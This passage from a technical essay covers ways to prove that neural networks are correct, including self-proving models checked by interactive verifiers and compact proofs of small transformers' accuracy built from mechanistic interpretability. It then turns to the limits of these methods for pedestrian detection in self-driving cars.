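A guard's task is easier if the network has to justify its answer. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover and accepts or rejects its claim. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum apply this to learned models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier, with two properties:

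- Soundness: for every input, no prover can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, except with a small probability.
- Verifiability: on inputs from a stated distribution, the model gives the right answer and convinces the verifier with high probability.

Only the second property depends on training. Soundness holds for every input and every model, so it still holds under distribution shift, adversarial examples, and even an undetectable backdoor. An attacker can still stop the model from proving its answers but can't get a wrong answer accepted.

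Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159, and also gives the multipliers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide this difference, so none can be larger than 53.

The verifier needs an exact definition of a right answer, and few perception questions have one. The satellite pose problem in the previous section comes close, because its certificate proves that no other pose fits the matched features better. A road sign could carry a digitally signed code, which a camera could check with the road authority's public key. This would prove that the authority issued the sign, but not that the sign is in the right place. The verifier would itself have to recognise pedestrians to check a claim that a frame shows none.

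In earlier work, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff showed how a prover can convince a verifier that a classifier is nearly as accurate as the best one in its family. For some families, the verifier needs far fewer labelled examples than a learner would, but for at least one it needs almost as many. A car buyer who only wants a limit on the classifier's error can get it from a held-out test, without a prover.

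### Proofs from a network's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used this approach to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers. The networks had on the order of 10,000 weights and were trained to output the largest of a few integers from 0 to 63. With four integers there are about 17 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional integer makes this proof at least 64 times longer.

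A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof only has to bound how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how strongly each number raises its own score as the answer. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful understanding of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern, because a short proof, like interval bounds, can't account for how much they cancel out.

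Later work has covered other small mathematical tasks. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. Their proofs took 30% of the time needed to check every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a method that turned a trained network into Python code for addition. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the network and the code always agree, but a developer could deploy the code instead of the network.

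All these tasks have an exact definition and inputs that a formula can describe, while pedestrian detection has neither. Pedestrian detection may also have no short algorithm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well. Similarly, a program extracted from a pedestrian detector might be as long and as hard to understand as the network.

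A guarantee for the whole car would still need a theorem about the monitor that detects when the world model is wrong. Let W be the set of frame sequences that the model allows for the street the car is on. The theorem would have to show that, except with probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, either the recorded frames belong to W or the monitor raises an alarm early enough for the car to stop safely. A second proof would have to show that, as long as the recorded frames belong to W, the car never hits anyone it could have avoided.

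Two different streets can produce the same frames, so the monitor would need another sensor. The theorem would also need a limit on how often redundant sensors fail together, which is missing.
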